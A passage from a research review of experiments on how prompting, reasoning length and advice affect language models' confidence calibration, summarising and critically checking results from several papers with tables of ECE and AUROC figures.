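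In this paper, the researchers also ran something close to the recalibration test by applying temperature scaling to the probabilities from each prompt. On SciQ, scaling reduced the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo with one guess from 0.243 to 0.095, while four guesses with scaling gave 0.056. For GPT-4, scaling almost eliminated the advantage of four guesses. Its ECE on SciQ was 0.052 with four guesses and 0.061 with one, and on TruthfulQA it was 0.135 with either prompt. Most of the benefit of four guesses was therefore a general lowering of confidence, which a statistical correction could also have produced.

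Another measure in the paper, the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers, depends on the order of the confidences, not their level. Four guesses raised it slightly on TriviaQA and lowered it slightly on SciQ for both models. On TruthfulQA it barely changed for GPT-4 but fell from 53.8% to 39.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo, even though ECE almost halved on the same questions. The fall could reflect worse answers, worse discrimination or both.

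### Later results with several guesses

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts on nine sets of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to doctoral level. Averaged over the sets, asking for several guesses cut the ECE of Claude 3 Sonnet from 0.332 to 0.163 and that of Llama 3 70B from 0.270 to 0.172. GPT-4o's ECE fell only from 0.232 to 0.217. The prompt also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points for Claude, three for GPT-4o and less than one for Llama.

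The results are more mixed in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025). With ten guesses, ECE was lower than the baseline on three models and higher on three others. It fell from 0.547 to 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and rose from 0.409 to 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. AUROC was lower on five of the six models, including the small open model Qwen3-8B, where it dropped from 0.817 to 0.604. However, the comparison changes both the prompt and the source of the confidence scores, which were token probabilities for the baseline and written numbers for the ten-guess prompt.

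A different technique, asking for several estimates of the same probability, has done no better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested it on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, a model judged how likely a keen birdwatcher was to be a lorry driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked directly, and a weighted average of 1.925% when asked for five estimates with weights, which ranged from 0.5% to 5%.

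Only one of 45 preregistered tests across the models found an effect as large as the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and that effect was harmful. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b gave lower probabilities to outcomes that the prompt had just said occurred. In a later experiment on problems with a calculable probability, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights in the averaging changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from asking for them.

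Language about alternatives does not necessarily lower confidence, either. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases in models' reasoning that raise confidence, and many of them, such as "maybe" and "option", suggest several possibilities without settling on one.

### Rating each candidate separately

When a model lists its guesses together, it can make their probabilities add up to 100% even if it knows nothing about the subject. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore had models rate each candidate answer in a separate conversation. In their example, a model that doesn't know the actor Kang Ji-hwan's birth year may give 60% to 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The total of 120% is a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, which a joint list would hide.

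Their correction divides the confidence c₀ in the chosen answer by the total over all candidates:

new confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the confidence in alternative i. A small separate model computes the weight wᵢ, which shrinks if the alternative overlaps with another or doesn't contradict the chosen answer. With full weights, the 60% for 1980 becomes 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. Sieck and colleagues rescaled people's judgments in much the same way, but here the maximum ensures that the correction never raises confidence. Applying the correction without the weights gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.358 on TriviaQA, worse than the 0.240 it had with no correction.

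When the models' token probabilities were available, the correction raised AUROC on all six models, for example from 0.644 to 0.729 on GPT-4.1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer an explanation based on a test on Qwen3-8B, where the total confidence over ten candidates tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. Dividing by the total then produces a differential shift, lowering confidence more on wrong answers.

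The result was different when they used only written numbers, as users of commercial models often must. They took the candidates from the ten-guess prompt, discarded the probabilities, and had the model rate each candidate afresh. ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.213 on GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. AUROC changed little, from 0.632 to 0.607 on GPT-4.1 and from 0.566 to 0.595 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rating candidates separately brought overall confidence closer to accuracy but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it required a model call for every candidate.

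### Explaining each possible answer

In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a model usually argues for one answer. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned before answering, especially when the answer was wrong, and compared this to people's tendency to believe what they have explained. If models share this tendency, having them argue for every answer might help.

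Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Think Twice Before Assure*. They told the model that each possible answer in turn was correct and asked it to explain why. They then put all the justifications into one prompt that asked for several guesses with probabilities. Because the order of the justifications affected the model's ratings, they shuffled the justifications and averaged the results. The method rated an answer the model had already given, so it could not change accuracy.

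For comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary chains of reasoning, which could all support the same answer. The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 on six datasets. The first two are about whether a review is positive or negative, the next two about whether one sentence follows from another, and the last two about common sense.

| Dataset | Several guesses only | With ordinary reasoning | With a case for each answer | Same, without shuffling |
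|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Flipkart | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| SNLI | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| HANS | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| PIQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

This is some of the better evidence that a deliberation prompt can improve discrimination. Making a case for each answer beat ordinary reasoning on all six datasets, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. The result also differs from Koriat's study, where writing a reason for each answer did not help.

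The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only one dataset, Flipkart, where AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.810. The method also depends on shuffling, without which it did worse on both sets of reviews than several guesses alone. They did not report ECE, so we can't tell from their results whether the probabilities were closer to the success rate.

### Recalling facts before reasoning

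A model that starts reasoning from the first fact it recalls may rely too heavily on it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by separating recall from reasoning. Their prompts ask the model to list the facts needed to answer the question, with sources, and then reason over them before answering.

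They tested GPT-3 on 329 questions, some with yes-or-no answers (such as whether Aristotle used a laptop) and others answered with a short phrase. Besides ECE, they used MacroCE, which penalises low confidence in right answers and high confidence in wrong ones equally. Raising or lowering confidence by the same amount on every answer leaves MacroCE unchanged, so it falls only if average confidence in right answers rises relative to average confidence in wrong ones.

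| Prompt | Share correct | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.3% | 0.303 | 0.546 |
| Generate knowledge first | 69.9% | 0.330 | 0.739 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.2% | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0% | 0.228 | 0.470 |

Fact-and-Reflection had the best calibration, but its accuracy was about three points lower than step-by-step reasoning's and six points lower than generating knowledge's. Generating knowledge produced the most correct answers and the worst calibration of the four prompts. Step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE slightly but made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

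These figures average two measures of confidence, both computed from token probabilities. One uses the probability of the answer's own text, and the other uses the probability of "True" when the model judges its answer. MacroCE improved from 0.678 to 0.529 on the first measure but only from 0.415 to 0.410 on the second. Zhao and colleagues left verbalized confidence out of their main comparison because it was the worst calibrated of the measures they tried, so the result is only indirect evidence about the confidence numbers a model writes.

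Small changes in wording affected calibration almost as much as the method itself. Asking GPT-3 to "generate some knowledge about the question" gave an ECE of 0.330. A shortened version of Fact-and-Reflection, which only asked what facts were needed and then asked for an answer, gave 0.264. That difference of 0.066 is close to the 0.075 by which the full method improved on the plain question.

Fact-and-Reflection also led the model to add warnings to some answers, for example that it lacked enough evidence. Warnings appeared in 8.8% of the 329 answers, or only about 29. Of the answers with warnings, 25% were correct, compared with 67% of the rest, so a user could check those answers first. With step-by-step reasoning, warnings were rarer and less informative, since 60% of the answers with warnings were correct, compared with 70% of the rest.

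### Supplying wrong options

A researcher can also supply the alternatives instead of having the model think of them. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had nine models answer questions freely and then choose between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Research on considering the opposite again inspired the method. SimpleQA, in the table, is a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models.

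| Model and questions | Share correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo, SimpleQA | 20.4% → 65.4% | 0.612 → 0.165 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% → 95.6% | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% → 95.4% | 0.025 → 0.048 |

The drop in ECE on SimpleQA is among the largest in this field, but it is weak evidence about deliberation. The four options always included the right answer, which made the questions much easier. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rose by 45 percentage points and its ECE fell by 45 points, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points and its ECE fell by 41. If the calibration errors were mostly overconfidence, as Chhikara describes them, both models stayed about 80% confident with and without the options, and their accuracy rose to about that level.

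On TriviaQA, where the models already knew most of the answers, ECE rose slightly. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence, but this cannot fully explain GPT-4o's result. Only 4.5% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.045 to its ECE of 0.083, and the rest must have come from underconfidence.

Supplied options are useful when a task comes with a complete list of answers, such as a choice between known diagnoses. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't guarantee that it is on the list, and this experiment does not test how omitting it affects confidence.

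### Estimating success without answering

Xu and colleagues proposed answer-free confidence estimation, which avoids long deliberation. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It answers them in a separate conversation, without stating its confidence.

In a useful control, the model answered the ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. Both versions ask for a count out of ten, so the main difference is whether the model has just answered the questions. The table shows ECE averaged over the nine sets of science questions.

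| Model | Confidence given with each answer | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

The paper swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. The 58% reduction in ECE that it reports for GPT-4o is Claude's, and GPT-4o's was 43%. Separating the two tasks kept accuracy within 0.3 points of the ordinary prompt's for all three models.

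Most of the improvement was on hard questions. On college biology, where the models got about 90% right or more, leaving out the answer raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama and from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude, because both became underconfident. Their estimates varied little with difficulty, so the method mainly lowered confidence at every difficulty level. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely, and its ECE on college biology stayed low.

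Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 SimpleQA questions. With the ordinary prompt, its mean confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. When it estimated its confidence without answering first, its mean confidence was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for the second method, which cannot be correct because ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, here 0.11. Even an ECE of 0.11 would be far better than the ordinary prompt's 0.56.

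A more basic limitation is that the method produces one number for each batch of ten questions, so it can show that a batch is difficult but not which answers are likely to be wrong.

### No direct replication of the human experiment

No published experiment appears to repeat Koriat's three conditions on a language model. Such a test would fix the model's answers before it writes any reasons, include a condition without reasons, and report the change in confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

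The comparison by Li and colleagues includes a balanced condition, with a case for every answer, but no condition in which the model argues only against its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) compares prompts built around counterarguments, explanations and goals on gpt-3.5-turbo. Combining the three improved calibration more than using any one alone. However, the task was to find fallacies in a text, and a counterargument to the text is not a reason to doubt the model's answer about whether the text contains a fallacy.

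*When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) includes a prompt that asks the model to explain its answer and another that challenges the answer. The challenge also pushes the model to express more uncertainty, so the model could be reporting lower confidence only because it was prompted to. In *iMAD* (2025), a single prompt has the model justify its answer, argue against it, and give a confidence for each side. This resembles Koriat's condition with one reason for the answer and one against, but *iMAD* lacks the one-sided conditions needed for comparison.

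Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, studied a system that writes one argument for a claim and one against, rates both, and combines the ratings with a fixed formula. Their results suggest that the two arguments leave out some of the model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini judged 74.8% of claims about common misconceptions correctly when the formula started from a neutral 50%, and 81.6% when it started from the model's own direct estimate of the claim. Starting from the direct estimate also raised accuracy on two other sets of claims, by 8 and nearly 10 percentage points.

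## Experiments on how long and in what way a model reasons

Many reasoning models let the user set a reasoning budget, which limits how much thinking text the model may produce before it answers. The results of two 2025 papers appear to conflict on whether this thinking helps calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in almost every comparison, but Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models grew more overconfident as their budgets increased.

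### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models, all of about 32 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, tested factual recall, and the other four contained hard multiple-choice questions in mathematics and other subjects. They gave every model the same instructions: work out an answer, assess your confidence step by step, then pick one of ten classes from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

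The paper reports that the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Its full results support only 32, because one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on one of the mathematics sets (0.105 against 0.094). The main results also give identical figures for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six sets, so one model's figures were almost certainly copied from the other's. These errors make little difference to the overall result, because the additional tests report separate figures for Qwen3, and it also did better with thinking switched on in most of them.

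Higher accuracy cannot explain the whole advantage. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its ordinary counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The way the models expressed confidence mattered more. In one additional test, Yoon and colleagues had the models write any probability they liked instead of picking a class. On TriviaQA, reasoning still improved both ECE and AUROC for all four base models. On NonambigQA, which was harder, it improved only AUROC consistently:

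| Base model | ECE, ordinary → reasoning | AUROC, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

When models could state any number as their confidence, reasoning made confidence a better guide to which answers were right, but on hard questions overall confidence stayed above accuracy. Most prompts in the question-answering tests did the reverse, bringing overall confidence closer to accuracy without making it a better guide to which answers were right. The improvement from reasoning is more useful because recalibration cannot provide it.

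### Which parts of the reasoning matter

To find out what produced the improvement, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model state its answer and confidence again after reading them. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed every alternative, revision and change of direction, leaving only the text that supported the final answer. They also tested the model with no reasoning.

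| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence contributed little to calibration. Considering alternatives and backtracking contributed most, and without them expected calibration error (ECE) was about as high as with no reasoning. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original in all three edited versions, so the differences in ECE come from changes in confidence.

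The pruning resembles Koriat's distinction between supporting and contradicting reasons, since GPT-4.1 deleted most of the reasoning against the final answer. But pruning had a modest effect on discrimination, and even one-sided reasoning gave a much higher AUROC than no reasoning. This suggests that considering alternatives mainly keeps confidence down, while some of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones comes from the supporting text.

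Hedges had an even clearer effect on the level of confidence alone. Without them, the model became more overconfident, but its AUROC rose. On TriviaQA, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to this two-value scale. However, grouping confidences only turns some comparisons into ties, so it can raise AUROC only if the original, finer distinctions were misleading.

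Another experiment comes closest to testing a deliberation prompt. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, including its alternatives and second thoughts, and had them reason the same way. For their baseline, they asked for confidence in a second message, which had already made some of the models worse. The table therefore uses the paper's results for the ordinary one-message prompt as a stricter baseline.

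| Model and questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.129 → 0.091 | 0.769 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE 3.5, TriviaQA | 0.130 → 0.096 | 0.749 → 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5, NonambigQA | 0.297 → 0.269 | 0.720 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.246 → 0.126 | 0.643 → 0.715 |
| EXAONE 3.5, NonambigQA | 0.302 → 0.279 | 0.721 → 0.759 |

ECE fell in all six cases and AUROC rose in five, although accuracy dropped by one to four points. So a prompt can produce some of the benefit without retraining. The experiment lacks a control with examples of ordinary, one-directional reasoning, so some of the gain may come from worked examples of any kind.

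### Raising the reasoning budget

Mei and colleagues ran two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more effort improved accuracy and calibration, but the results differed by dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

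This pattern would arise if confidence stayed high whatever the difficulty, because ECE would then depend mostly on accuracy. Across their five datasets, Mei and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and ECE of −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and −0.69 for Claude. Where extra thinking produces more right answers, it brings accuracy closer to confidence. It produced few more on SimpleQA, because a model cannot work out an obscure date it doesn't know.

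Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, ECE was higher with high effort than with low effort, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals mean confidence, so the models were more confident in their mistakes by those amounts. This is harmful, but it doesn't show that discrimination got worse. To show that, we would also need the change in confidence on questions the models always got right, where it may have risen as much or more.

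Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report a more striking result in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had models predict the hidden labels. As the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0 to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), its labels went from 6% too confident on average to 21.3%. On a second dataset, in which cancer experts had classified the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

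Here "overconfident" means that the model's average label was higher than the experts'. The model was asked to estimate how sure climate scientists were, but not how sure it was of its own estimates. It could judge its own reliability accurately and still be biased towards "high confidence" on every statement. The result is evidence of bias in the model's judgments and bears only indirectly on calibration as defined here.

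Extra thinking didn't make the labels more accurate either. Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about ±5.6 points, so the early peak could be due to chance.

Search had a far larger effect. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 88.3% of the statements correctly, and its average excess on the four-level scale (scored 0 to 3) fell from 0.265 to 0.097. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the model had lacked evidence, not reasoning ability. But the reports are public and print the label in brackets after each statement, so the search could have found the label itself. The experiment therefore shows that search helped more than longer reasoning, but not that evidence improves a model's judgment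 of uncertainty.

### Explaining the conflict

Yoon and colleagues mostly compared different models, while the other two papers changed the budget of a single model. This difference does not seem to explain the conflict, because Yoon's comparisons within a single model also showed better calibration with thinking. R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.150 on TriviaQA with no reasoning and 0.042 with its full chain of thought. If the advantage of reasoning models came only from their training, thinking would have had no effect in these comparisons or made calibration worse.

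Yoon and colleagues also stopped models at eleven points between the start and end of the chain of thought, inclusive, and had them state an answer and a confidence at each. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination improved steadily in nearly every case. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

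The type of task explains only part of the difference. SimpleQA, TriviaQA and NonambigQA all consist of short factual questions, yet more thinking accompanied worse calibration on SimpleQA and better calibration on the other two. SimpleQA is much harder, so models have more chances to make confident mistakes.

The range of budgets is a better explanation. Yoon's comparisons run from no long reasoning to the amount a model writes by default, whereas Mei's start with a model that already reasons and make it reason longer. When Yoon and colleagues extended finished chains of thought by appending the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. The two papers are compatible if a reasoning model's usual chain of thought helps calibration and additional text helps only when it leads to better answers. The climate results don't fit this account, since the lean grew from the first few hundred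 tokens, but they measure something else.

The length of reasoning by itself seems to matter little. Two of the studies discussed below examined it directly, and neither found that longer reasoning raised confidence. But the budget experiments did not examine what the additional text contained, so we can't tell from them whether the models used it to consider new alternatives or to restate a conclusion. The three models in those experiments are also several generations old, and the size of the effects may differ in current models.

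### Token probabilities and agreement between samples

The result can reverse depending on how confidence is measured. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and computed their confidence in several ways, including the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer, the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct, and the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one.

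Each measure's score is its prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one and about 0 if the ranking is random. The table shows how a step-by-step prompt changed this score for Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary model.

| Task | Answer's probability | Probability of "yes" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
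| General knowledge about images | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Reasoning made the answer's probability a much poorer guide to whether it was correct on every task, even the two where reasoning raised accuracy. Agreement became a better guide on three of the four tasks, all but identifying pets, where step-by-step reasoning is of little help and slightly lowered accuracy.

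Welch and colleagues argue that a model has usually stated or implied its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer. The final answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, so the model gives it a high probability whether or not it is correct. Sampling avoids this problem because the model reasons from the start for each sample and may reach a different conclusion.

They tested the explanation on 3,900 general-knowledge questions for which the model's answer appeared in its reasoning. They replaced each mention of the answer in the reasoning with a blank, kept the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. On visual mathematics, blanking the answer also helped, but blanking random words did considerable damage,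 probably because it removed steps of the calculation.

The length of the reasoning could not explain the inflated probabilities. Among equally correct answers, those with longer reasoning had lower confidence, presumably because models write more about questions that are harder for them.

This resolves some of the apparent conflict between papers that use different measures, but not the disagreement between Yoon and Mei, who both used written confidence. Asking the model may not fully avoid the problem either. The probability of "yes" remained reasonably reliable under a step-by-step prompt on three tasks, but it ranked answers worse on all four tasks in a version of the same model that its developers had trained to reason than in the ordinary version.

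### The lock-in account

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why thinking might inflate confidence. A language model generates each token based on the text before it. On this account, the model forms an early guess, which becomes part of that text, so every later step tends to agree with it. As the reasoning gets longer, it also gets more consistent. If the model bases its confidence on that consistency, a larger reasoning budget raises its confidence without making it any more likely to be right than it was at the first guess.

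Their model makes this precise. Suppose that the first guess is wrong on a share ε of questions, and that c is the average confidence in those wrong answers after a given amount of reasoning. If confidence in right answers causes almost no excess, then

overconfidence ≈ ε × c

As the budget grows, c rises and ε stays fixed, so overconfidence must grow. This follows from the assumption that the model never abandons its first guess, but Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes do.

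Their experiment is too small to test the account properly. They wrote 47 trick questions on topics such as counting and logic, and ran each one three times. Their instructions varied the amount of reasoning, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed all four conditions. Of 1,368 responses, 574 (42%) contained a usable answer and confidence figure. Responses with low confidence may omit the figure more often, which would make the remaining answers look more confident than the full set.

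The results also go against the prediction. With no reasoning, the small model's mean confidence was about 95% and its accuracy 46%. With the most reasoning, its confidence was about 98% and its accuracy 74%. Confidence rose slightly, as predicted, but accuracy rose far more, so overconfidence fell by about half, from 49 points to 25. The paper bases its claim of harm on ECE, which it reports was worst with brief reasoning. Those ECE figures cannot be right. The paper reports an ECE of 0.015 with the most reasoning, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 0.245.

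The blanking experiment by Welch and colleagues provides better evidence for part of the account. It shows directly that stating a conclusion in the reasoning raises the probability of the matching answer. They also found that this probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the reasoning went on. Yoon's experiment with interrupted reasoning found a different pattern for written confidence, which became steadily better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the factual questions changed little between the beginning and end of the chain, so the models had probably settled on many of their answers early. This suggests that a model's written confidence can still change after an early guess, at least when the reasoning goes on to consider alternatives.

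### Confidence before and after thinking

If thinking provides useful information about an answer, confidence stated after thinking should separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated before it. *CALIBER* tested this with two models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, trained to state both. Each model was rewarded during training when its confidence before thinking matched its success rate over many attempts at the question, and when its confidence after thinking matched whether that particular answer was right. The table shows how many percentage points higher mean confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones.

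| Questions | 7B, before → after | 30B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (BigMathDigits) | 15.9 → 29.0 | 2.4 → 22.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.8 → 5.8 | 0.2 → 14.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 12.7 → 27.3 | 1.4 → 27.2 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 5.7 → 12.9 | 0.2 → 9.1 |

The gap widened in all eight cases, which is a differential shift. Overall confidence rose in some cases and fell in others. On TriviaQA, for example, the smaller model became more confident after thinking and the larger one became less confident.

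The larger model's improvement partly reflects a poor starting point. Its confidence before thinking averaged between 88% and 94% on every dataset, including SimpleQA, where it got about 5% of the questions right. The model had evidently learned little about which questions it could answer.

The same paper contains a cleaner comparison between two simpler training methods. Both rewarded the model for stating a confidence that matched its success rate over many attempts, but one had it state confidence before thinking and the other after answering. On TriviaQA, both versions of the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.183, but the AUROC was 0.495 for confidence stated before thinking and 0.868 for confidence stated after answering. The confidence stated before thinking was therefore no better than chance at identifying right answers, which cannot be seen from ECE alone.

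These results support asking for confidence at the end. Xu and colleagues obtained lower ECE from estimates made without answering, but those estimates covered whole batches of questions, so the findings don't conflict. However, the *CALIBER* experiments used specially trained models, so a prompt alone may produce a smaller difference. The experiments also don't separate the effect of thinking from that of seeing the finished answer.

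### Wording in the reasoning

Particular phrases in the reasoning may affect confidence even when they add nothing to the argument. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* analyzed reasoning from seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using regression to find phrases whose frequency predicted the probability of the chosen option. Phrases that went with higher confidence included, surprisingly, "maybe", as well as "answer wait let" (the analysis dropped common words). Phrases that went with lower confidence included "really stuck" and several from word problems, such as "km upstream". Phrases that predicted confidence often had little connection with accuracy, and the length of the reasoning did not affect confidence.

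This correlation doesn't show that the words cause the confidence, because a word problem about boats may simply be hard. So the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. But when they told the models to use those phrases, ECE also fell in five of the seven. If the phrases themselves raised confidence, the second instruction should have made overconfidence worse. Some of the effect probably comes from giving the model an extra instruction about its reasoning, regardless of its content.

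Changes in accuracy complicate the comparison further. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 50.1% when it avoided the phrases, and that increase alone would reduce overconfidence.

Another test made the phrases less likely as the model wrote, without using instructions. A mild penalty lowered ECE in several models and generally preserved accuracy, which is better evidence that wording has some influence. Banning the phrases outright gave inconsistent results and sharply reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy.

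The researchers also checked whether phrases found on three datasets mattered on the other two. Telling five models to avoid the phrases lowered ECE in all five, bringing confidence closer to accuracy. But it also lowered AUROC in three of them, by as much as 0.176, so their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

### Prompts for models that already reason

Prompts that shape ordinary models' reasoning seem to do much less for reasoning models. Mei and colleagues tested four prompts on four reasoning models: a plain request for an answer and a confidence, a request for step-by-step analysis, a request to break the question into steps with a confidence for each, and a request for five guesses. Averaged over the models, accuracy and calibration were nearly the same with all four. One would expect this if the prompts mostly asked for work the models already did, although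 averages can hide opposite effects in different models. Effects were larger when a model searched the finished reasoning for flaws in a second pass.

Yoon and colleagues found that two of these prompts affected calibration and discrimination differently in ordinary models. They tested four models on the two factual datasets, using a baseline that already included step-by-step reasoning and the ten confidence classes. Asking for a confidence after each of four steps lowered ECE in seven of the eight comparisons but also lowered AUROC in six. Asking for four guesses raised ECE in all eight but also raised AUROC in five. The several-guesses prompt therefore made overconfidence worse when models had already reasoned about the question and their confidence, although it had appeared to reduce overconfidence when compared with a single guess made without reasoning.

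## Experiments on opposing advice and attachment to one's own answer

In the experiments so far, arguments against an answer usually came from the model itself. They can also come from a user, another program, or a line a developer adds to the prompt. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how models weigh such advice and whether it matters that their own first answer is still visible.

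### Advice with a stated accuracy

The main experiment gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. After the model chose one, a second message described advice from another language model and gave that adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. In half of the conditions the first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Researchers can't hide a first answer this way from people, who remember what they said, but a language model has access only to the text in the conversation.

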